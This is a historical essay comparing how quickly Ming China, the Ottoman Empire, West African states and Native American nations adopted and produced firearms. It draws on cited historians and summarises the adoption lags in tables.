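According to Noordam (2021), *Securing the emperor, securitising the guns*, Ottoman guns had reached China by the mid-sixteenth century, but the Chinese acknowledged their existence only at the end of the century. Zhao Shizhen included the Ottoman gun in an illustrated manual first printed in 1598, and designed his own version with a blade on the stock. The copying lag was therefore about 50 years. Great Ming Military says that the army slowly adopted some of Zhao's early designs, including this one, but gives no evidence that thousands were made.

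Noordam attributes the delay to court politics. The Ottomans and the Portuguese were rivals, and the guns may have been part of an Ottoman offer of alliance against Portugal. Accepting the offer would have involved the emperor personally in military diplomacy. The civil officials who ran the government disliked activist emperors, and they controlled what he heard about Ottoman intentions. They could have kept him from getting involved by presenting the contact as a danger. Noordam sees a parallel in how officials handled a later embassy from the Dutch East India Company.

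The theory can partly explain why the same bureaucracy welcomed the folangji. Gifts from foreign rulers came with requests, but Wang Hong got his guns from defectors and defeated enemies, so copying them put the emperor under no obligation.

Two other facts fit this explanation less well. By the sixteenth century, provincial arsenals and private workshops were making many of China's guns, as Noordam himself notes in the handgun study. Officials in Beijing could have held back the Ottoman gun only if the few samples stayed close to the court. Officials also did not keep Ottoman guns secret from one another. Zhao's grandfather, a senior judge, had told him that the city-state of Turpan used Ottoman firearms to defeat a Chinese-backed army at Hami, on the north-western frontier. Kang dates that war to 1473–1493. He believes that Zhu Wan, the governor who attacked Shuangyu, was referring to the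 same story in 1548, but Zhu's remark is so brief that another scholar reads it differently.

(If the guns at Hami were Ottoman arquebuses, the copying lag would be more than a century. They were probably something simpler, since Kang places the birth of the true matchlock musket in the German lands around 1500.)

A simpler explanation is that the Ming had little need for the Ottoman gun until the 1590s. In 1558 they were already making arquebuses by the thousand, and the Ottoman gun was at best an improvement on them. Then in 1592 Japan invaded Korea with large numbers of muskets, and the Ming sent armies to fight the Japanese. Zhao wrote his manual to help China outgun them. The war explains the timing without any intrigue at court, but it doesn't explain why nobody even described the Ottoman gun for half a century. Noordam's theory is still useful there, though Noordam offers it only as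 a possibility and the evidence for need is stronger.

### Heavy cannon

The last type was a large European muzzle-loader that the Chinese called *hongyipao*, "red-haired barbarian cannon", after the Dutch. China already had big guns. Great Ming Military describes a breech-loader of about 620 kg called the "Invincible great general". But it was weak for its size because it leaked gas at the breech, its barrel was fairly short and its chamber limited the powder charge. A muzzle-loader has a solid breech, which avoids the leak.

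Noordam dates China's adoption of the new cannon to the 1620s. Two surviving versions of one military treatise reflect the change. The version in an encyclopedia of 1620 does not mention the cannon. The other version, in a book whose oldest surviving copy dates from 1632, adds a war junk armed with them.

The lag again depends on how narrowly the type is defined. Counting from 1595, when Dutch fleets first sailed for Asia, the use lag was at most about 35 years and may have been much shorter. The Portuguese had brought a muzzle-loading cannon, the *falcão*, a century earlier, and the Chinese took it up at once. There was therefore almost no lag if all European muzzle-loaders count as one type, but a lag of more than 100 years if heavy cannon are treated separately and the count starts at the Portuguese arrival in 1517.

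Court politics mattered here too, but this time it helped foreign guns get adopted. The Manchus were threatening to overrun China from the north-east, and Jesuit missionaries saw an opportunity. *The Trojan Gun* (Noordam 2012) describes how they dressed and lived as Chinese scholars and offered European science to gain access to the emperor, hoping to spread Christianity. They tried astronomy first, and when that failed, they had more success with military expertise. Converts among the scholar-officials gave them connections at court. The scholar-officials were divided by region and faction, and competed for influence with eunuchs and military men, which makes it harder to believe that they acted as a single group to keep out the Ottoman gun.

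### The lags side by side

The table gives the arquebus two rows because its first contact is in dispute.

| Gun | First contact | Copying lag | Use lag | Production lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folangji | 1517 | about 5 years | about 5 years | roughly 12 years |
| Arquebus, from Shuangyu | 1548 | under 10 years | 12 years or less | 10 years or less |
| Arquebus, from probable earlier contact | 1521 | 20 years | 20 years or more | up to 37 years |
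| Ottoman arquebus | about 1550 | about 50 years | 50 years or more | none recorded |
| Heavy cannon | 1595 or later | not securely dated | up to about 35 years | not securely dated |

The times Ming China took to copy the folangji and the Ottoman arquebus differ by a factor of ten, so neither can be treated as a fixed trait of the Ming state.

The main difference between the two cases was how much the Chinese stood to gain. The folangji was far better than Chinese cannon, and the Portuguese were firing it at Chinese ships. When the Ottoman gun arrived, Chinese smiths already had another arquebus to copy, and the raiders on the coast were not using the Ottoman gun.

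## How long did the Ottomans take to build a gunpowder army?

The Ottomans were probably using cannon within 8 to 16 years of first meeting them, but more than a century passed before thousands of their foot soldiers are known to have carried handguns. Both figures are rougher than those for Japan or China, because nobody recorded when the Ottomans first saw a gun. Handguns also improved greatly during the second period, so it doesn't measure how long the Ottomans took to copy a single design.

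The Ottoman Empire began in the late thirteenth century as a small Turkish principality in western Asia Minor. Gabor Agoston, the leading historian of its guns, used the account books of its foundries and powder mills. In *Guns for the Sultan* (2005), he writes that firearms had reached Hungary and the Balkans by the mid-fourteenth century and that the Ottomans knew of them by the 1380s.

### The missing first encounter

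*The effects of the gunpowder technology in the demise of the frontier lords* (Simsir, 2022) collects the early evidence. The first known use of cannon in the Balkans was in August 1378, when the defenders of Kotor, on the Adriatic, fired three large guns at Venetian warships. Guns became fairly common in Bosnia in the 1380s and spread to Serbia between 1382 and 1386. In 1386 Serbian troops fought in the Ottoman army against the Karamanids, a rival Turkish dynasty, and they probably introduced the Ottomans to guns. The best available date for the Ottomans' first contact with guns is therefore 1386, but it is inferred from the fact that the Serbs had guns and served in the Ottoman army that year.

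The first Ottoman use of guns is just as hard to date. Some accounts have the Ottomans firing cannon at the battle of Kosovo in 1389, but Simsir considers this unclear. Simsir also cites Johann Schiltberger, a crusader the Ottomans captured in 1396, as evidence that Sultan Bayezid I formed a special unit armed with arquebuses in the 1390s. But the sentence Simsir quotes describes only Bayezid meeting stubborn resistance, sending for more men and ordering someone to bring arquebuses. It doesn't mention a special unit, and the word "arquebuses" comes from an 1879 edition, so the weapons may have been much simpler guns. Agoston (2023), in a chapter of *Global Military Transformations*, dates the specialised corps of gunners, armourers, gun-carriage drivers and bombardiers to the fifteenth century.

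The siege of Constantinople from 1394 to 1402 is better evidence. According to Agoston's earlier work, which Simsir cites, the Ottomans used primitive cannon there. The chronicler Aşıkpaşazade dated the Ottomans' first use of guns to 1423, when cannon fire from the Ottoman defenders of Antalya killed the Karamanid leader. If he was right, the use lag was 37 years.

Even 37 years would not have been unusual. *Old and New Technology and its Operators in the Fourteenth and Early Fifteenth Centuries* (2023) notes that guns took several decades to come into use everywhere in Christian Europe and the Muslim world.

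### From primitive cannon to 1453

Early Ottoman cannon made little difference. The army had some when it took Salonica in 1430, but Simsir describes soldiers climbing nearly intact walls from ladders and siege towers while archers covered them. Agoston believes cannon became tactically important only in the 1440s.

Mehmed II captured Constantinople in 1453, 67 years after Serbian troops had probably introduced the Ottomans to guns. By then, his army had the largest cannon anyone had ever brought to a siege. In *War-Winning Weapons*, Agoston (2013) accepts that gunners helped to breach the walls, along with miners and sappers, but notes that the besiegers still relied on traditional siege engines. They also had more men and better supplies, and no army came to relieve the city. General histories nevertheless often credit guns with this victory and four later ones, according to Agoston.

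### Learning from the Hungarians

The Ottomans learned faster when an enemy was beating them. In the 1420s and 1430s the Hussites, religious rebels in Bohemia, fought from lines of fortified wagons. A typical wagon carried 18 to 21 people, but only two had handguns and four to eight had crossbows. The Hungarian commander John Hunyadi adopted the tactic and added small cannon and more guns.

In 1442 an Ottoman army under Şehabeddin Pasha met these wagons in battle. In Simsir's reconstruction, the Hungarian heavy cavalry charged and then withdrew, Ottoman light cavalry chased it, and the pursuers ran into a formation they had never faced. The Hungarians killed much of the Ottoman light cavalry, and in the following year's campaign Ottoman raiders avoided approaching the wagons.

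According to Agoston, the wars of the 1440s forced the Ottomans to copy the weapons and the wagon fortress. Börekçi (2006), in *A Contribution to the Military Revolution Debate*, finds that janissaries (the sultan's elite standing infantry) fought with firearms inside such a fortress from at least the mid-fifteenth century, for example at the battle of Otlukbeli in 1473. The Ottomans therefore took about 8 to 31 years to adopt the formation.

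The wagon fortress served the Ottomans well against armies that had fewer guns. At Chaldiran in 1514, the Safavids of Persia used no firearms and charged the fortified camp. The Mamluks of Egypt had dozens of field guns and some arquebusiers at Marj Dabiq in 1516, but their cavalry could not break through the wagons. The next year a new Mamluk sultan, Tumanbay, fought at Raydaniyya with matchlockmen and a wagon fortress of his own. He had much of the right equipment but lost because the Ottoman sultan, Selim I, learned of his plan and went around the guns.

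### Handguns among the janissaries

According to Agoston, the janissaries gradually received arquebuses from the first half of the fifteenth century. The earliest useful count is for the battle of Chaldiran, where about half of the 10,000 janissaries had them. Earlier studies put 12,000 to 20,000 janissaries at the battle, but even with 10,000, about 5,000 carried arquebuses, five times as many as Nobunaga had at Nagashino 61 years later.

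Most janissaries carried firearms by the mid-sixteenth century. According to Börekçi, who cites Agoston, not all of them had matchlocks until the reign of Murad III (1574–1595). The corps therefore took more than 120 years after getting its first arquebuses to equip every janissary with a firearm.

The janissaries were one of the best-armed infantry corps in the world, but they were also a small part of the army. Süleyman I, who ruled from 1520 to 1566, usually took about 60,000 professional troops on campaign. Most were cavalrymen without guns, whom he paid with grants of land revenue. For his victory over Hungary at Mohács in 1526, his chancellor, Celalzade Mustafa, counted 4,000 janissaries with firearms, while Mustafa's brother Salih wrote of 10,000. In an army of the usual size, that would be 7% or 17% of the professional troops.

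The janissaries may have fired in rotating volleys at Mohács. Mustafa described nine ranks behind chained cannon, firing "rank by rank", and a miniature painted in 1558 shows the front rank kneeling to reload while the second fires. But Börekçi concludes that this evidence is inconclusive, since the men could have been shooting quickly without truly rotating.

The evidence is firmer for the years around 1600. Abdülkadir Efendi, a secretary in the artillery corps, described three ranks of janissaries taking turns to fire and reload in 1605. He was describing a drill, although Agoston counts it as use in combat. A miniature from about 1605 is better evidence for combat, since it shows three such ranks in a fight near Nicopolis in 1597.

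By then the Ottomans were behind in infantry firepower. During the Long War of 1593–1606 in Hungary, up to three quarters of the men in some Habsburg infantry units had firearms. Lala Mehmed Pasha, an Ottoman commander, wrote in about 1603 that most of the enemy were musketeers on foot, while most of his own men were horsemen and few knew muskets well. Börekçi cites one historian's count that the Ottomans lost 63 of 83 engagements, though most were small skirmishes.

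The government responded by expanding the janissaries from 24,250 at the start of the war to more than 42,600 by the end. By 1596 it had also raised 20,000 other infantry with guns, mostly for garrison duty. Training was not the main obstacle. Börekçi estimates that a recruit could learn to use a simple musket in a few hours, although firing well in formation took weeks. Janissaries who began drilling in Istanbul in January 1594 left for Hungary that April.

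Two lags in the same war have clear start dates. In 1595 the Habsburgs took Esztergom from Lala Mehmed by firing all their cannon at one spot on the wall and then hitting the same spot with one gun at a time. Lala Mehmed used this method at Eger a year later. In 1598 the Habsburgs blew open the gates of Győr with the petard, a bomb whose design they had tried to keep secret. Two petards later fell into Ottoman hands, and by 1602 the governor of Buda had made similar bombs and exploded them among the troops besieging him. The Ottomans thus took at most four years to copy the petard, and they had samples to study.

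### Who made the guns

Mehmed II got much of his early cannon-making expertise from foreigners. The military history site Weapons and Warfare describes his cannon-maker Urban as a Hungarian whose craft had probably come from southern Germany. Another founder, Jörg of Nuremberg, was working for the king of Bosnia when Mehmed conquered the country. Mehmed captured him and made him cast cannon until he escaped to Vienna in 1480. Local founders also learned the trade, and in 1464 Munir Ali cast a 17-tonne bronze gun modelled on Urban's great cannon of 1453.

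The Ottomans kept using foreign experts long after they could cast their own guns. Agoston finds captives, converts and adventurers from Europe serving them into the eighteenth century. In Japan, one foreign smith supplied a missing step, while the Ottomans had a steady flow of specialists who brought new methods as rival powers developed them.

The state used this knowledge to produce guns on a large scale. Weapons, munitions and ships were the only major industries it managed and paid for. According to Agoston, the Imperial Cannon Foundry in Constantinople made hundreds of guns a year, weighing about 300 to 600 tonnes in total. In the 1680s and 1690s it finished two or three a day. Eighteen provincial foundries, from Hungary to Iraq and Egypt, supplied local needs and saved the cost of hauling heavy guns across the empire. The empire also had plenty of copper, so its founders could cast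 large and medium guns in bronze, which made them lighter and safer than iron guns of similar calibre.

Ottoman powder mills could make 600 to 970 tonnes a year in the sixteenth century and 760 to 1,000 tonnes in the seventeenth. If the powder was three-quarters saltpetre, making that much in the sixteenth century would have required 450 to 730 tonnes of saltpetre a year. Ayduz, in *A New Book on the Ottoman Military History*, reports Agoston's finding that the empire supplied its own raw materials and met its powder needs until the mid-eighteenth century. Japan's gunners, by contrast, were still importing saltpetre in the 1570s.

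These figures show how large the industry became but not when, and none of them includes handguns. Ottoman gunsmiths did make musket barrels by coiling flat steel into a spiral, and these were less likely to burst than European barrels with a straight seam. But to date when they were making handguns in the thousands, we have to assume that Ottoman workshops had made most of the 5,000 arquebuses at Chaldiran.

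### Did the Ottomans fall behind?

An older school of historians argued that the Ottomans could not keep up with European weapons. Kenneth Setton blamed the "extreme conservatism of Islam", and Eric Jones blamed a military despotism that discouraged borrowing and invention. Keith Krause classed the Ottomans as "third-tier producers" who relied on imports. One version of this argument starts with the battle of Lepanto in 1571, where the Ottomans lost almost their entire fleet and its guns. They then supposedly came to depend on English and Dutch arms, and ran short when that trade faltered in the 1660s.

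Agoston replies that political and military leaders decided whether to adopt guns according to their needs and means, and that Islam had very little to do with it. The account books contradict the claim that the empire could not make enough weapons. They also show that most Ottoman cannon were small or medium pieces, not the clumsy giant guns described in popular histories. Ottoman bronze was about nine-tenths copper and one-tenth tin, much like European bronze. Geoffrey Parker repeated some of the older claims in his influential 1988 book on Europe's military revolution, but revised those passages in 1999.

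Agoston has by far the better evidence on production. His evidence on quality is weaker, because a gun made from the right mix of metals could still be bad if careless casting left holes in it. He concedes that the question of quality is hard to settle. He also finds that the Ottomans used too many different calibres, which made ammunition harder to supply.

Production also doesn't show how quickly an army changed. Kadercan, in *Strong Armies, Slow Adaptation*, rejects the idea that culture blinded Ottoman rulers but still thinks they were slow to adapt. Agoston himself calls the transfer of European technology "somewhat delayed". He argues that the delay did little harm because the fundamentals of European firearms changed little before the end of the eighteenth century. In his view, good supply and continued borrowing let the Ottomans keep pace until the end of the seventeenth. He attributes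 the Europeans' later lead mainly to better drill, command and administration, and only to a limited extent to better guns. *Weapons and Warfare* describes a larger technical gap in the eighteenth century but says the Ottomans had closed it by the century's end.

### The lags, and how far the start date moves them

The table uses 1386 as first contact for both cannon and handguns.

| Lag | Starts | Ends with | Length |
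|---|---|---|---|
| Cannon, use | 1386 | Siege of Constantinople, 1394–1402 | 8–16 years |
| Cannon, copying | 1386 | Urban's guns, by 1453 | 67 years or less |
| Handguns, use | 1386 | Candidate dates for the first handguns, 1394–1465 | 8–79 years |
| Handguns, production | 1386 | About 5,000 arquebuses at Chaldiran, 1514 | 128 years or less |
| Wagon fortress, use | 1442 | Mid-century, or Otlukbeli in 1473 | about 8–31 years |
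| Petard, copying | 1598 | Bombs at Buda, 1602 | 4 years or less |

Agoston dates the arrival of guns in the Balkans to 1350. If the Ottomans had met them that early, the first four lags would each be 36 years longer. The use lag for cannon would at least triple, to between 44 and 52 years, but the production lag for handguns would grow by only about a quarter, to 164 years.

Using a later start date changes the production lag more. The Ottomans certainly faced handguns in Hunyadi's wagons in 1442, and counting from then to Chaldiran in 1514 gives 72 years. Even that may overstate how long they took to copy the arquebus, since Kang dates the first true matchlock muskets to about 1500, 14 years before Chaldiran.

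## Why did West African states buy muskets in bulk but rarely make them?

West African rulers could buy muskets cheaply from several competing nations, so they had little reason to set up their own gun works. By the late eighteenth century, European ships were delivering between 200,000 and 400,000 guns a year to the region. Yet historians have found no evidence that local smiths made complete guns in that century, and the best-known exception, the workshops of Samori Toure, came about a hundred years later. Guns also spread slowly, with more than 200 years passing between first contact and the first large armies of musketeers.

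### The first two centuries

Portuguese ships reached the West African coast in the mid-fifteenth century, and in 1482 the Portuguese built a fort at Elmina, on the Gold Coast (now Ghana). *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade* (Whatley, 2017) reports that early Portuguese traders were quick to show the power of their weapons, so 1482 is a reasonable date for the Gold Coast's first contact with guns.

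Some Portuguese arquebusiers went on campaign with the armies of Benin, a kingdom in what is now southern Nigeria, but Benin's own troops had no guns, according to *Firearms and Warfare on the Gold and Slave Coasts* (Kea 1971). These campaigns therefore don't end the use lag. The historian Jacob Egharevba wrote that firearms arrived in Benin in the late fifteenth century, and later writers credited its conquests to a monopoly on them, but Kea rejects this account.

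Whatley gives two reasons why guns stayed scarce. The Catholic Church forbade Christians to sell them to non-Christians, and matchlocks worked badly in tropical climates. Smugglers still took small quantities of guns to Benin in the 1530s from São Tomé, an island under Portuguese rule. But the ban could limit supply as long as the Portuguese had few competitors.

Dutch and English traders, who were Protestants, ignored the ban. A trader named Barbot wrote that the Dutch armed two small Gold Coast states, Fetu and Kommenda, to encourage them to rise against the Portuguese. Gunmen were still rare and expensive. According to an account published in 1624, a king of Accra paid musketeers about £16 each, more than four times what a male slave cost on the coast in 1682.

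Sales grew from about the middle of the century. Denkyira, an inland state, began expanding around then, using guns bought from the Dutch, according to EBSCO's *Emergence of the Guinea Coast States*. English ships were carrying guns by the 1660s, though not on every voyage, and the Portuguese began selling them too because they feared losing trade. Even so, England's Royal African Company shipped only 2,615 guns a year between 1680 and 1685.

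### Coast, forest and savanna

Coastal armies adopted muskets first. Kea's sources describe Fetu's army in the 1660s as mainly spearmen, swordsmen and musketeers, and the men of Elmina as carrying muskets and spears. Neither description mentions archers, so the musket was probably already the main missile weapon there.

Further inland, armies used both guns and bows for longer. Akwamu, a state inland from Accra, could raise 12,000 musketeers in the early eighteenth century, but archers were still an important part of its army. Asante, the forest kingdom that came to dominate the region, had bowmen as late as 1807.

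The main change came with the flintlock, which needed no burning cord and replaced the matchlock in the trade during the 1680s. *The Import of Firearms into West Africa in the Eighteenth Century* (Richards, 1980) dates a revolution in warfare to the 1690s on the Gold and Slave Coasts and in coastal Senegambia. The historian John Thornton, whose work Whatley draws on, explains that guns helped in the forest because shot could go through shields that stopped arrows and through the undergrowth where troops took cover. Their great advantage in Europe was piercing armour, which few West African soldiers wore.

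Guns took longest to reach the savanna. Its armies had long relied on horses, which came from across the Sahara and could not survive in the forest because of the tsetse fly. Segu, a warrior state on the middle Niger, got a steady supply of guns only after the mid-eighteenth century. In Futa Jallon, in the highlands of modern Guinea, guns were still rare in 1794, although the neighbouring Susu had better access to the coast and nearly all carried guns.

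Thornton argues that Futa Jallon lacked guns because it could not get them, not because its leaders thought little of them. Its king sold slaves for guns and powder whenever he could. States nearer the coast also had good reason to stop guns from moving further inland. Asante's victory over Denkyira in 1701 depended on getting firearms while cutting off Denkyira's supply, and Asante later banned arms shipments to its northern territories. The lag inland therefore reflects both how well neighbours controlled the trade and how quickly people learned to use guns.

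### How many guns arrived?

*The Import of Firearms into West Africa 1750–1807* (Inikori, 1977) gives the best-known estimate of imports, 283,000 to 394,000 guns a year. Inikori built the figure from other records because English customs officials did not list guns separately.

The published range appears to be calculated from the 150,000 to 200,000 guns a year that English makers supplied for the African trade. That supply includes at least 50,000 guns from outside Birmingham, a figure Inikori calls a "very conservative guess" based on scattered business papers. If English guns made up 45% of all imports, the total was 333,000 to 444,000. Subtracting the 50,000 or so that went to the Congo–Loango coast, further south, gives the range.

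The result depends on the 45% English share, which Richards thinks is probably too low because ports on the Continent re-exported an unknown number of English guns to Africa. If Inikori's production figure already includes those guns, a higher English share means a lower total. At 60%, for example, the range would fall to between 200,000 and 283,000.

Other estimates differ widely.

| Estimate | Area and date | Guns a year |
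|---|---|---|
| Eltis and Jennings | West Africa, 1680s | 20,000 |
| Richards | Gold and Slave Coasts, by 1730 | 180,000 |
| Inikori | West Africa, 1750–1807 | 283,000–394,000 |
| Eltis and Jennings | West Africa, 1780s | 200,000 |

Whatley reports figures from David Eltis and Lawrence Jennings, who found a tenfold rise in a century. Their figure of 200,000 for the whole region in the 1780s is hard to reconcile with Richards's 180,000 for two stretches of coast half a century earlier. Richards calls his figure tentative and thinks the average for 1700–1750 was well below it because European wars interrupted the trade.

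Counts for single carriers are more reliable. A Dutch company in Middelburg exported 15,000 guns a year from the 1730s to 1754, according to Kea, and Danish ships carried about 90,000 between 1781 and 1789. Two of the smaller carriers shipped on this scale, so total imports must have been many tens of thousands a year, even if Inikori's range is too high.

Many of these guns were never used in war. The trader J. Swanzy told a British parliamentary committee in 1816 that war used less than one barrel of gunpowder in a thousand on the Gold Coast, and that people fired nearly all the rest at funerals and for amusement. As a trader, he had reason to make the business sound harmless, but import figures still can't be read as counts of armed soldiers.

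### Guns and the slave trade

Slave sellers were the keenest buyers of guns, and Inikori found that sellers of farm produce showed no such preference. Many historians have therefore suspected a cycle in which people used guns to capture slaves and sold the slaves for more guns. Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn described it as an arms race in which a state without guns was in danger and had to sell slaves to buy them, because it had nothing else in great demand. Thornton disagrees. He thinks African states were building larger armies for their own reasons, and that this raised the demand for guns.

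Whatley tested the idea with annual figures for the British trade from 1699 to 1807. Customs records gave the value of all goods and of gunpowder sent to Africa, and a database of slaving voyages gave the number of people the same ships carried away. Whatley used powder as a proxy for guns because there was no annual series for guns and a gun is useless without powder. Powder exports and slave purchases had a correlation of 0.80, but that proves little because any two series that grow over a century tend to correlate.

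Whatley therefore used a vector error-correction model. It estimates the long-run relationship between several series, then tests how each of them moves after one has strayed from that relationship. Two results matter here:

- After years when powder exports were unusually high, British ships bought more slaves the following year.
- After slave purchases rose, powder exports kept rising for another two or three years.

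The first result is weak, with a p-value of 0.204 in the basic model, so chance alone would produce an effect at least this large about one time in five. French or Portuguese traders must have bought some of the people captured with the help of British powder. Whatley allowed for this by giving powder more weight in years when Britain dominated its main slaving ports, and the p-value fell to 0.053.

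Whatley also tested whether other imports would give the same result, replacing powder with each of 17 other goods. Four did, where chance would normally produce one or two. One was wrought iron, which may have included guns, but the others were glass, one class of textiles and miscellaneous manufactures, which are of little use in capturing people. The model may therefore partly reflect the growth of trade in general.

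Another test used the spare capacity of British powder mills. When a war ended, the government stopped buying powder, and makers had plenty to sell cheaply to Africa. The test implied that 10% more powder led to nearly 2% more slaves being purchased a year later. But peace also revived Atlantic shipping in general, so slave purchases could have risen without the extra powder.

(Whatley also writes that a 1% increase in powder raised slave exports by an average of 50% over five years. That cannot be right as worded, because ordinary yearly changes in powder would then have had absurdly large effects. The study's other five-year estimates suggest a rise of about half of 1%.)

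The second result is stronger and more relevant to why so few people made guns. A ruler with captives to sell could count on European traders to bring more powder, and presumably more guns, within a few years.

### What local smiths did

West African smiths mostly repaired guns. They had plenty of work because many imports were cheap and the climate damaged them. In 1755, an official at Cape Coast Castle complained that glued gunstocks would never last in the hot, moist air. Whatley found no evidence of gun manufacture in West Africa in the eighteenth century. The nineteenth-century record is less clear. An 1828 word list for Gã, the language spoken around Accra, includes a term for a gunsmith, and Kea cites several works on gunmaking in Benin and the Yoruba states. But a gunsmith may only have repaired guns, and none of this evidence shows large-scale production.

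Some people made gunpowder too. In 1796 the explorer Mungo Park came across Moors making a poor grade of it on the way to Segu. In the early eighteenth century, people at Ardra, on the Slave Coast, used a weaker powder than Europeans did, as European powder tended to burst the guns there. Most powder came by sea. Britain alone sent 47 million pounds to Africa in the second half of the eighteenth century, according to the Economic History Society's *The British gunpowder industry and Atlantic slavery, c.1701-1807*. That is about 430 tonnes a year, roughly half the yearly capacity of the Ottoman Empire's mills in the seventeenth century.

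### Why they didn't make whole guns

Price was probably the main reason. In 1682, traders exchanged one male slave for two Dutch muskets, at about 35 shillings each. Richards found later deals that exchanged one slave for 24 to 32 guns, but none at a similar rate before 1700. Slave prices roughly tripled between 1680 and 1720, so the later guns would have cost only about 7 to 9 shillings each. Some of the fall may reflect a cheaper type of gun, but Richards also found that gun prices dropped sharply in those years.

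A local smith would have struggled to compete with imported muskets. By Qi Jiguang's estimate, boring the barrel alone would have taken a month. English makers divided the work among specialists and sold in bulk. In the last five months of 1771, one Liverpool gunmaker, Thomas Falkner, supplied 4,991 guns to a single slave-trading firm. Competition also kept margins thin. In 1752, when a rival proposed cutting the price of the cheapest African guns by 2.5%, the Birmingham maker Samuel Galton calculated how much his firm would lose by matching the cut.

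Iron was another obstacle. European ships brought iron bars as well as guns, so smiths who relied on imported metal had to pay a trader's mark-up on it. In coastal Guinea-Bissau, people used imported iron for other weapons and for digging tools, which were much easier to forge than a gun barrel.

The anthropologist Jack Goody argued instead that African smiths lacked the skill to make guns. Others point out that without waterwheels to drive their bellows, many smiths could not get a forge hot enough to make good barrels. These difficulties may have been real, but skill alone doesn't explain the contrast with Japan. The smiths of Tanegashima also didn't know how to do one crucial step, but imported guns there were few and very expensive, so the step was worth learning. West African smiths would have had to master the whole craft to make guns that ships were already delivering cheaply by the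 thousand.

Interruptions in supply were too short to change this. In April 1756, at the start of a war with France, Parliament banned private exports of arms and gunpowder. Liverpool merchants protested that they could not trade with Africa without them, and by October the government had agreed to let the merchants resume these exports. African buyers could also buy from the Dutch, the Danes or the French.

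But a shortage was not enough to create a gun industry either. Futa Jallon was short of guns for decades, and there is no record of its smiths making them. Native American nations also continued to depend on imported guns.

### Samori Toure's workshops

Samori Toure built an empire in what is now Guinea and Mali, and fought the French from 1882 until they captured him in 1898. From 1885 he replaced his army's older weapons with the Gras, a French single-shot rifle that took metal cartridges, and with Kropatscheks, which could fire several shots before reloading. Both were far more complex than a trade musket. He employed more than 400 blacksmiths to repair guns, and some learned to copy the Gras. He also sent gunsmiths to train at the French armoury in Saint-Louis, Senegal.

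Unlike earlier rulers, Samori faced an enemy that was trying to cut off his supply of modern guns. The French pressed him to buy only from their own posts, and in 1890 the colonial powers signed the Brussels Act, which restricted imports of modern rifles but still allowed some sales of flintlocks. Samori could not rely on traders for the guns he needed, so making them locally was now worth the effort.

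The only available output figure comes from a popular history article by Sea Lion Press, which says the gunsmiths made about twelve guns a week, or roughly 600 a year. Samori's army numbered 30,000 to 35,000 in the late 1880s, so arming all of it at that rate would have taken about fifty years. Making as many guns as Falkner sold to one customer in five months would have taken eight years. With 400 smiths, twelve guns a week is one gun per smith every eight months, so most of them must have spent their time on repairs. Samori kept buying rifles for as long as he could find sellers.

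### The lags

The table counts mass use from the point when an army had musketeers in the thousands.

| Lag | Starts | Ends with | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use, Gold Coast | 1482 | Musketeers at Accra by 1624, or in Fetu's army in the 1660s | about 140–185 years |
| Mass use, any gun | 1482 | Akwamu's 12,000 musketeers, 1700–1730 | about 220–250 years |
| Mass use, flintlock | 1680s | Akwamu's 12,000 musketeers, 1700–1730 | about 10–50 years |
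| Production, muskets | 1482 | Not reached by 1898 | more than 400 years |
| Copying, Gras rifle | 1885 | Samori's copies, by 1898 | 13 years or less |

The low end of the first range is doubtful because the musketeers at Accra may have been Europeans. The gap between the two figures for mass use shows how much the wait depended on supply and the type of gun. Once traders sold a reliable gun freely, large armies had it within a generation or two.

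"Not reached" is the most accurate entry for musket production. Buying muskets was a better choice than making them for most of those 416 years, so entering that figure could lead readers to think that smiths spent four centuries trying to reach mass production.

Samori's workshops don't change that entry. They made modern rifles, for which adoption time is counted from the 1880s. At twelve guns a week, they would have made their first thousand in under two years, and several thousand if they kept going for most of the 1890s, but that rate comes from one popular account.

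## How did Native American nations arm themselves without making guns?

Native American nations bought guns with furs, deerskins and captives, and the most powerful ones received many more as diplomatic gifts. They learned to shoot, repair guns and cast bullets, but not to make guns or gunpowder. How long a nation waited for guns depended mainly on whether anyone nearby would sell them. One displaced nation seems to have gone from facing guns to raiding with them in about six years. The Mohawk took about thirty years, and most nations in the Southwest took about three centuries.

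### Many first contacts

Guns reached different parts of Native North America at different times. Silverman's *Thundersticks* (2016) follows their spread from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth, and Friedemann's *A book review of "Thundersticks"* reproduces long passages of the book. Guns moved west from the Atlantic colonies, south from Hudson Bay and north from French ports on the Gulf of Mexico. On the Pacific coast, traders sold them from ships in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, and Native buyers carried them east.

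Some nations faced Native enemies with guns before they could buy any themselves. The Eries, who lived near the Great Lakes, had no firearms when the Iroquois attacked them in 1653–54. In Silverman's reconstruction, survivors fled to Virginia and sold captives there for guns. By 1659 Spanish officials in Florida had heard of northern raiders with English muskets. If these were the Eries, their use lag was about six years, or longer if Iroquois gunmen had reached them before 1653. Less than ten years after they arrived in Virginia, their neighbours had guns too, and the newcomers moved south to raid people who still fought with bows.

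### The Mohawk, 1609–1643

The Mohawk were the easternmost of the five nations of the Iroquois League, in what is now upstate New York. Their first contact with guns came in July 1609, when the French explorer Samuel de Champlain joined a war party of their northern enemies and fired an arquebus at them. The Dutch trader Harmen van den Bogaert visited them more than 25 years later, in the winter of 1634–35. According to O'Connor, a cartoonist who adapted van den Bogaert's journal, the Mohawk kept asking the visitors to fire their guns but did not yet own any.

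According to the *Journal of New Netherland 1647*, a Dutch colonial account, the first gun sellers were English. They charged as many as twenty beaver pelts for a gun and ten to twelve guilders for a pound of powder. Dutch settlers near Fort Orange (now Albany) then sold their own guns to the Mohawk, and traders from Holland brought over many more. Silverman writes that a musket cost the Dutch about 12 guilders, while twenty pelts could fetch up to 120 guilders in Europe.

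French Jesuit missionaries recorded how quickly the numbers grew. About 500 warriors set out in late April 1641, and those who reached the French post at Trois-Rivières in June brought two French captives they were willing to return. According to the missionaries' account in *The Jesuit Relations and Allied Documents*, one captive reported that the warriors had 36 gunners "as skillful as the French". The warriors hoped to be given thirty more guns. The French governor gave them blankets, hatchets and knives, and the talks collapsed. When his boats opened fire on their fort, the gunners shot back from behind trees while the other warriors carried away the canoes and baggage.

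Two years later the Mohawk had 300 arquebuses for 700 or 800 fighting men, enough to arm about 40% of them, according to the 1642–43 report in *Les Relations des Jésuites*. The missionaries had a reason to exaggerate because they wanted France to send help, but the Dutch journal gives a similar figure of 400 armed men. The Mohawk also had plenty of ammunition. In June 1643, twenty of them fired more than a hundred shots at the fort of Montreal just to distract the French from another attack nearby.

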